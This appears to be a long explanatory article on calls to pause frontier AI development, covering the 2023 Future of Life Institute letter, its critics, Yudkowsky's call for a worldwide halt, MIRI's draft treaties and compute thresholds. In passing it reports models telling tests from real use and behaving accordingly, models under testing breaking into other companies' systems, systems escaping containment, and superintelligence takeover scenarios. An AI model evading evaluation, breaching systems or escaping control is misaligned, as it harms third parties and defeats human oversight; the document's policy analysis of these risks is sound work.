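# Calls to Pause AI Development: Who Would Decide Whether a More Capable Model May Be Built, and by What Test

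## What does it mean to decide whether an AI model may exist?

Calls to pause AI development are public proposals to stop companies, temporarily or indefinitely, from training AI models more capable than existing ones. The first to draw wide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Campaign groups, researchers and legislators have since drawn up other proposals, and in 2026 senior people at the AI companies joined them. The proposals differ in almost every detail, but they are all based on the view that no company should decide alone whether to build a more capable model.

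Governments mostly control how products are sold and used, and more rarely forbid people to make them at all. A drug company, for example, can make a new compound in its laboratory long before a regulator lets it sell the drug. In a footnote to the 2023 letter, the institute listed some technologies that it thought society had halted, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. Whether AI models belong with these technologies depends partly on how developers make them and on what can happen to a model once it is made.

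### Training runs and their size

The proposals are mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights start out random, so the network at first produces nonsense. The developer has it predict each next word in a large amount of text and, after every batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The model's abilities come from these adjustments, and nobody writes them in by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

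A model comes into existence through a training run, a computation that produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. Developers usually follow the first and largest stage of training with post-training, which makes the model better at following instructions and reasoning, and more likely to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the data, staff and computers for a leading system built from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

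Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second, a confusingly similar unit, measures the speed of a chip.) A common rule of thumb gives the total for the main stage:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of weights, and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits the training text. The six comes from the operations needed per weight for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four more to work out how the weight should change. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. On 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would last a little under four months.

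A compute threshold is a number of FLOP (floating-point operations) above which a rule regulates or forbids a training run. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it, which explains much of the threshold's appeal to people who write rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets such a threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run in its summary of key findings, and estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

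The legal and ordinary senses of "frontier model" don't always cover the same models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, since early 2025, developers have increasingly improved their models through post-training and by using more computation when the model answers, and less by making them larger. A model can therefore be among the most capable of its time and still fall below a fixed number of FLOP, which is a problem for any test that relies on that number alone.

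### Before training and before release

A government could step in before training, to decide whether a model may exist, or before release, to decide whether people outside the company may use it. A long time can pass between the two. In early 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version from February 24. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, and did not plan to offer it generally. A law that covered only public release would have had almost nothing to forbid, even though the model existed and people were using it.

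Internal use of this kind is routine. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, though they think the gap has since shortened. They add that internal models may have access to the company's code, security systems and training infrastructure, and that some staff use versions without the usual safeguards. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reported that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. California has since introduced some through SB 53. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes use by the developer's own staff. It addresses internal use separately, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks they find, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Internal use can also affect outsiders. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026)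 reported in *AISN #78* that in the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing broke into other companies' systems.

A model's weights can also leak. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive, and running a copy needs far less hardware than training the model did. In early 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA over the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days of its release, as Akhil (2023) noted in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. No company can recall such copies, and whoever holds one can train the safeguards away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence runs to December 2025, contains no confirmed case of deliberate theft. California's legislators still took the possibility seriously, and their definition of catastrophic risk covers the development and storage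 of a model as well as its use.

All this favors an early decision, but deciding early has a serious weakness because there is no model to test yet. Evaluators can give a finished model dangerous tasks before release and see how it does, though the results are imperfect because some models can tell a test from real use and behave accordingly. Before training, a regulator must judge indirectly from the planned number of FLOP, the behavior of earlier models, and the developer's safety plan. Deciding early will therefore block some models that would have been harmless or very useful, while deciding late will let some dangerous models be built and rely on the company to contain them. Which error seems worse depends on how much damage one thinks a model could do before release. If it could do little, controlling release is enough, and there is little reason to pause training.

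The boundary between the two points is also blurrier than the words suggest. Developers save working copies of a model during a training run. Delaney and colleagues note that while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, copies without safeguards existed alongside the standard version. By the time a developer declares a model finished, something very like it has usually been running for a while, so a rule about whether a model may exist has to take effect before the training run begins or early in it.

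### Who decides when no law does

Unless a law forbids a training run, the company with the chips, data and money decides whether to start it. The US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They do not require companies to seek permission to train a model.

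At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Each company judges for itself what is appropriate, and does so while its rivals are training too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Several signatories run the companies or lead their research, so the statement comes partly from people who make these decisions, though it also suits them because it shifts some of the responsibility elsewhere. Even so, a company that thinks a pause would be wise may reasonably expect that stopping by itself would only hand the lead to a competitor.

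### Pause, moratorium, prohibition

People use these words loosely, and a good deal turns on the differences.

A pause is a temporary stop, voluntary or ordered, to training models above some threshold. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter first asked AI laboratories to pause voluntarily for at least six months. A moratorium is a pause imposed by a government or a treaty, and the letter called for governments to declare one if the laboratories did not act quickly. A prohibition has no end date and lasts until stated conditions are met, or permanently. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

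A company that declines to join a voluntary pause can keep training, and may gain by it. A moratorium removes that choice, but only within the government's jurisdiction. The more important difference between a dated pause and a prohibition is who has to win the argument. When a six-month pause runs out, training resumes unless somebody makes a successful case for extending it, whereas a prohibition stays in force until somebody makes a successful case for allowing training. If the evidence about safety is still unclear after six months, as it may well be, training is therefore likely to resume under the pause but not under the prohibition.

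A fourth word, pacing, became common in 2026. It means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that pacing does not mean halting model training, and that the aim is to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. A limit on speed is milder than a ban, but it still requires someone to set it and some way to tell whether a company has exceeded it.

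### Authority and criterion

Each of these proposals must specify who decides, whom the decision binds, and who enforces it. The bodies that decide and enforce can be different. For example, a treaty conference might set a limit that binds only the states that sign, and leave each state to police the companies on its own soil. Enforcement depends on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to the agreement. Without verification, a restriction can't be enforced, so only those willing to comply voluntarily will follow it.

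The other question is what criterion determines which models the restriction covers and what lifts it. The lifting condition may be a date, a test result, a vote or a scientific judgment.

A hypothetical rule might bar companies from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP until researchers know how to make such models safe. Developers could tell whether the rule covered a model, because they can count the operations in advance. But the rule doesn't specify who would inspect the data centers, and a company might escape it by moving abroad. The condition for lifting the restriction is a bigger problem, because researchers disagree about what would show that a model is safe. With such a vague criterion, the person or body with the right to declare that researchers knew enough would decide when the restriction ended, and would therefore hold most of the power. A fixed end date would avoid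 this problem, but it would ignore whatever researchers had or had not found out by then.

California's SB 53 contains a useful standard for judging the coverage half. When officials recommend changes to the law's definition of a frontier model, they must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the definition applies, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders could verify it. A FLOP count does fairly well on all three. An ability threshold, such as "more capable than any human expert", is closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure the ability of a model that does not exist yet. The drafters of a pause therefore have to choose between a test they can apply before training and one that measures the abilities people fear, or find a way to combine the two.

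### The proposals by date

The exact dates of three of the 2026 entries come from press reports. The June date is from Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the July date is from Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the date of Amodei's essay is from Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

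- March 22, 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, open letter from the Future of Life Institute
- March 29, 2023: *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *TIME*
- 2023: the plan of PauseAI, a campaign group that started in May of that year
- October 22, 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence
- November 2025: draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
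- 2026, on various dates: bills from legislators
- June 4, 2026: *When AI Builds Itself*, blog post from Anthropic
- July 28, 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, statement by employees of frontier AI companies
- September 3, 2026: Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*
- September 12, 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, essay by Amodei

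## What did the 2023 six-month pause letter ask for, and of whom?

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week before the letter's date, and only a very small number of developers could train anything more powerful. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If that failed, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published on March 31 to answer critics, adds that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market.

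### Laboratories first, governments in reserve

Before making its request, the institute asked whether people should automate away all the jobs or develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and wrote, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Yet it addressed its request to the companies those leaders run.

Asking a company to pause doesn't concede that the company should decide whether to go ahead. The laboratories could have stopped within days, whereas most governments would have had to pass a law first. OpenAI had also already conceded part of the argument. The institute quoted a recent OpenAI statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast their use of computing power grew. The institute replied that the time for both had come.

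The letter asked the laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. It didn't say who would choose the experts, and it gave no legislature or regulator a vote on the protocols. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and several other measures, but the letter didn't require any of these before training resumed. If every laboratory had agreed at once, the companies would have decided when to stop and, with the unnamed experts, when to start again. Elected governments would have had a role in stopping training only if the companies failed to arrange the pause themselves.

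The institute named no government and no legal power to forbid a training run, and it didn't say how soon "quickly" was or who would judge that the laboratories had failed. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that the letter also didn't explain how verification would work. Kahn also quoted Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the company Landing AI. Ng thought a moratorium unrealistic without government enforcement, but he opposed enforcement too, because he thought governments pausing technologies they don't understand would set a terrible precedent. One can reject his view of governments and still agree that a moratorium would need enforcement. In its FAQs, the institute guessed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.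 That is plausible, but only if each company can tell that the others are keeping their word.

The institute cited genetic engineering as a precedent. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s because of possible hazards, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 researchers and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest. This fits the order proposed in the letter well, since researchers stopped first and the rules followed. But most of those researchers worked in universities and depended on public grants, which gave governments leverage over them, whereas the AI laboratories of 2023 were mostly companies spending private money and competing for customers.

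### GPT-4 as the dividing line

GPT-4 made the letter's limit easy to picture, because anyone could try the model and see roughly what it could do. But the limit was also vague, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. For example, a model might write better code than GPT-4 but worse essays.

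The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Developers could then have calculated in advance whether a run was covered. The institute didn't supply a threshold, and would have struggled to, because OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the institute's accompanying paper for governments, relied on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, who put the figure at about eight times the computation of the next largest model and about 70 times that of GPT-3. A competitor that wanted to respect the pause would have had to trust such an estimate or ask OpenAI.

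### When would the pause have ended?

The institute asked for a pause of at least six months but did not say what should happen after that. The pause can be read as a fixed term that the laboratories might choose to extend. It can also be read as conditional, because the institute wrote that nobody should build powerful AI systems until "we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks.

The institute's later explanations didn't settle what would end the pause. In the FAQs it described a pause of six months and dropped the words "at least". In a newsletter of the same day, Akhil listed the letter's governance measures, such as new regulators and liability rules, as things to put in place before laboratories trained even larger models. *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on April 12, describes a pause that lasts until the laboratories have protocols to make their systems safe. Within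 three weeks, the institute had described the end of the pause as a date, as a condition that depended mainly on governments, and as a condition that depended mainly on the companies. If the date alone ended the pause, training could have resumed in September 2023 without any protocols. The institute didn't say in the letter what should happen in that case, though it was always likely. It conceded in the FAQs that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

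The condition about confidence is also incomplete because it doesn't define "we". The word could mean the signatories, AI researchers in general, or the public acting through governments, and these groups would probably become confident at very different times. The institute sensibly added that the confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects, but it didn't say who would decide whether those requirements had been met.

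The institute set a stricter standard for the protocols: any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, where a judge or jury decides whether a doubt is reasonable, but there was no equivalent here. In a footnote, the institute cited as legal precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles require that AI systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker demand. Most people consider the risk posed by a car reasonable, but nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that a car will never hurt anyone.

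Applying the standard to the protocols rather than to each model lets inspectors check compliance before a training run, when there is no model to test. The difficulty is then showing that the protocols work. In the same letter, the institute wrote that not even the creators of these systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. If that was true, no auditor could honestly have certified a protocol within six months, and a pause that depended on meeting the standard would have lasted for years.

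### What the institute asked of governments

The Future of Life Institute wrote *Policymaking in the Pause* for governments, and meant it to be useful whether or not the laboratories paused. None of its seven recommendations is a moratorium, although the letter had asked governments to impose one if a pause could not be enacted quickly.

The institute's recommendation on computing power comes closest to controlling whether a model may exist. It wanted governments to make access to large amounts of specialized computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, including a detailed plan for minimizing the risks. To enforce this, governments would monitor the use of data centers on their territory, and chips would carry built-in software able to alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs. Sellers of chips and cloud computing would have to know who their customers were,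 because some Chinese companies had got around US export controls by renting computing power from cloud providers.

This partly supplies the verification missing from the letter. As worded, though, it has a loophole, because access would depend on the "completion" of the assessment, and the institute didn't say that an official must approve it or could refuse. A company that completed an alarming assessment, with a plan attached, might still have been entitled to its chips.

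Other recommendations would take effect later in a model's life. Independent auditors would have to certify general-purpose models trained with a lot of computation before anyone deployed them. New national agencies would set the threshold for oversight, require impact assessments and have the power to act on what they found. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. The institute also asked governments to require watermarks in models so that developers could trace leaks, to set standards for labeling AI-generated content, and to spend more public money on safety research. It cited an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe, compared with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022.

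The institute admitted that governments might not be able to do all this in six months, but a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while they started. This is probably the best argument for a short pause, because the pause could be worthwhile without a breakthrough in safety research. But it would help lawmakers by holding back the laboratories, which gave the laboratories little reason to volunteer.

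### Who signed, and why

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, signed it. So did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and three research scientists at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

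The early list of signatures was unreliable. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that someone shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready, and pranksters added false names, including the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. The institute then began checking signatures. Its own count was 27,565 on May 5, 2023, and its page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026. Some writers give much higher figures, possibly because they include names the institute had not verified.

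In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to find out what the letter's signatories wanted, since a signature alone reveals little about that. The two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through a form. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample was very small and biased. The signatories who contributed may have been the ones with the most to say.

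Almost none of the signatories in the sample had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

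Some signatories hoped the letter would give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for caution and believed they had slowed down. Others wanted to influence regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many wanted the public to pay attention. No signatory in the study thought AI could be left entirely to the free market, though they disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Vardi and two others mentioned treating advanced AI like nuclear or biological weapons, while Perilli didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work.

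If these 37 signatories are at all typical, the signatures suggest that many people in the field no longer wanted companies to make these decisions alone. They are poor evidence that experts thought the proposed pause would work or that GPT-4 was the right threshold.

### The critics

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at an MIT event in April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but that it was adding other things to GPT-4 that raised safety issues the institute had left out entirely. The month before, OpenAI had announced plugins, which let outside developers connect GPT-4 to new information and have it take actions on a user's behalf.

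Altman had an obvious interest in the matter, but his objection is a good one. A model can become more dangerous without a new training run if its developer connects it to the internet and lets it act. The institute suggested a computing threshold, which answers Mitchell's question about where the line is but does nothing about plugins. Altman's remark also exposes a different weakness. If OpenAI had no plans to train a larger model that spring, it could have joined the pause with little disruption for as long as that remained true, and carried on with the work that worried him. He offered no alternative line on that occasion. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that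 the statement's 22 words hardly contained more nuance.

Researchers cited in the letter also objected to it. Its first footnote begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On March 31 the four replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, posted by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. These harms included the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data without permission, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking,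 but finding these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype".

The institute wrote of giving society a chance to adapt. The four researchers replied by rejecting the idea that the public's role is to adjust to what "a few privileged individuals" decide to build. In their view, arguing about how fast companies should go concedes too much, because it lets the companies choose the direction.

The institute replied in its FAQs that it cared about present harms too, had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them, and saw no need to choose. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that citing researchers' work meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question. He also denied that the campaign was meant to hold back OpenAI to benefit Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the institute, and said Musk had no part in the drafting. A government can regulate both kinds of harm,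 and the liability and auditing rules in *Policymaking in the Pause* would have helped with some present ones, but the pause itself would have done nothing about them because it left every existing product on sale. The institute chose to put the pause in the headline, and most of the public argument was about it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed, but he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. His main concern was what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, and he warned that the thresholds on the way there might not be obvious to those crossing them.

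The institute's allies hardly disagreed with him, at least about the length of the pause. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) quotes Bengio as saying that six months would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere". Whether that is a good answer depends on what one expects to follow a short pause. Bengio hoped it would give people time to prepare something more ambitious. But it could also have used up the political will for a longer pause, reassured the public, and left companies free to resume. Nobody paused, so there is no evidence either way.

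### After the six months

No leading laboratory joined the pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI decided not to start on GPT-5 that spring, but this didn't count as joining the pause, because the company never promised to hold off for six months and no outsider could have checked whether it did. By the end of May, the Future of Life Institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought competition had intensified, as it wrote in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023).

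The Future of Life Institute returned to the subject in September, as the six months ran out. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies acknowledged a pause might be needed but would not say when or how they might slow down. The US Congress had held hearings, the White House had held emergency meetings, and the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, but Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there were no new laws. The companies had not paused, and governments had not imposed the moratorium that the letter requested as a fallback. Governments were paying much more attention than they had in March, though, which is what many of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study had wanted.

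By then the institute wanted governments to require the registration of large accumulations of computing power, and to license the deployment of powerful systems only if their developers had proved them safe, secure and ethical. Unlike the letter, this proposal would have put the burden of proof on the company and given the decision to a public body. But the license covered deployment, so a company could still have trained a model and used it internally without one.

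### What the institute asks for in 2026

In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in 2026 it moved its proposed licensing requirement back to before training. In *Statement*, issued on September 24 during the UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026) demanded that every country immediately adopt licensing regimes that force companies to guarantee their systems are controllable and safe, "both pre-development and pre-release". He also called for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and for a halt to the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. He said countries should bar from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

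The request is no longer addressed to the laboratories. Aguirre, now the institute's president, argued that the companies had shown they could not regulate themselves, and referred to systems escaping containment during the summer. Excluding companies from markets also gives a country some power over developers beyond its borders, which the 2023 letter lacked. A European government can't inspect a data center in Texas, but it can bar the owner from selling in its own market. The threat is weaker against a company that keeps its best model for its own use.

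The test is still unsettled. Requiring a guarantee of safety before development has the same problem as the 2023 protocols, because the licensing body would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and Aguirre did not say what evidence should satisfy it. Halting recursive self-improvement would require a different kind of inspection, since a FLOP count measures the size of a training run but not whether people or an AI system designed it. Regulators would have to examine how a company does its research and decide how much human help is enough to allow the work.

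## How would an international treaty halt the training of more capable models?

A country that licenses every training run on its own soil still has no power over runs abroad. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this problem in a March 2023 article in TIME by calling for an indefinite worldwide halt, which states would enforce even against countries that refused to join, by force if necessary. In 2025 he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two draft treaties that show what such a halt would involve.

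### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky begins by predicting that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses present methods to build an AI much smarter than people. Even an AI that didn't hate people would kill them if its goals took no account of them and it was capable enough to pursue those goals at their expense.

Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't make superintelligence safe by learning from failures, as they usually do with dangerous technologies, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. The first attempt that matters therefore has to succeed. In 2023 he saw no plan for achieving that, and he thought AI's abilities were advancing far faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them. He wanted the halt to have no end date, since nobody could say how long the missing research would take. He also wanted it to be worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries,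 because he believed a superintelligence would kill people everywhere no matter who built it.

He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and limit the computing power used in any training run. They would lower the limit over the years as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought members should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. In the most notorious passage of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that allied nuclear countries should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He wasn't proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons, but he accepted the risk because he thought some people would survive a nuclear war and nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence.

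That comparison justifies force only if the training run is fairly likely to be fatal. Yudkowsky believed that a run producing AI smarter than people would be, but that nobody could tell in advance which run would produce it. Stopping every run above a ceiling would therefore mean threatening force over many runs that would have done no harm. How acceptable that is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and how far the ceiling is below the dangerous level.

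### Who joins first, and who decides

The earlier of the two drafts, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from MIRI's technical governance team. It keeps much of the earlier draft's wording but changes who would hold the power.

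Both drafts forbid states to develop superintelligence, which they define as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a model that is still in training. The drafts therefore presume that anyone who trains above the permitted limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the legal test is how many FLOP the training uses.

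Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to start the agreement together. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think developers in other countries would catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to join, partly because only members could own or make AI chips in large numbers, and partly because the two founders could sanction states that stayed out. They concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to this.

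They therefore outline a slower path in six stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin sharing information. Later they would notify each other of large training runs, and they would negotiate binding limits only in the third stage. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps like these, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

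The drafts also create different institutions. In the table below, a challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where a member suspects a violation.

| | MIRI agreement | Book treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first; others may be added | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Voting | Consensus, so each member has a veto | Majority for most decisions, two-thirds for a few |
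| Other member states | May recommend amendments, and may join discussions if the council selects them | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets overall policy and elects council members |
| Approving a medium-sized training run | Written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors | Approval by the agency, presumed after 30 days without a reply unless the agency extends the period |
| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays within the agency unless it finds a violation |
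| Ordering a challenge inspection | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |
| Amending the text | Consensus of the council | No member state objects |

In both drafts, a technical staff does the daily work under a director-general, whom the council appoints for four years and may reappoint once. The book treaty calls the whole organization the International Superintelligence Agency. Its permanent members have no vetoes, and small countries have some real influence.

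Under the MIRI agreement, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the signatures of an American official and a Chinese one, and France might have no vote on the rules they applied. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who leads in AI, and argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer states must consent to changes. Their argument is realistic about the two founders, the United States and China, because no halt would work without them, but it is less persuasive for other countries. The proposal would move the decision about more capable models from a few companies to two governments, and roughly 190 other countries would have to accept the result or face pressure to do so.

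### Which training runs would the drafts forbid?

Both drafts set the same thresholds. States would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have released the weights of many of these, so nobody could stop people from using them, but a government could still stop people from improving them much.

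These limits are low. California's threshold for a frontier model is 100 times higher than the level at which the treaty would ban training, and Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4 is about 500 times higher. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures, so training it would have been illegal. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they needed a test that works before training, so they limited FLOP instead. They set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, to leave room for error and for better algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses.

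Before starting a medium-sized run, a developer would report it, submit the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give the agency supervised access to the data. Under the MIRI agreement the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors could ask for working copies of the model during the run, and the agency could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behavior. Both drafts allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and an exception can cover a run above 10^24 FLOP.

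In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had also proposed a treaty banning training above an agreed amount of computation, in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They would leave the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, whereas the MIRI draft establishes one. But they would also have states prepare and test emergency response plans, which the articles of the two later drafts do not require. The omission matters because a halt may begin too late or fail, and governments would then need to know how to shut down a model that was already running.

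The MIRI drafts would allow all existing models to remain in use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think that running these models could do much to help create superintelligence. They warned that if developers had already trained a dangerous model, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as new training. A few months later, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, a model with hacking abilities. A treaty that controlled only new training would have left that model running, so the drafters' assumption about existing models already looks weaker.

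### Finding the chips

A FLOP limit does not work if a government or company can train in secret. The draft treaty is meant to prevent this by controlling chips, which are easier to find than software. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Members would locate and gather these clusters within 120 days and send the agency a register of them, updated at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running permitted models, and large data centers could stay where they are.

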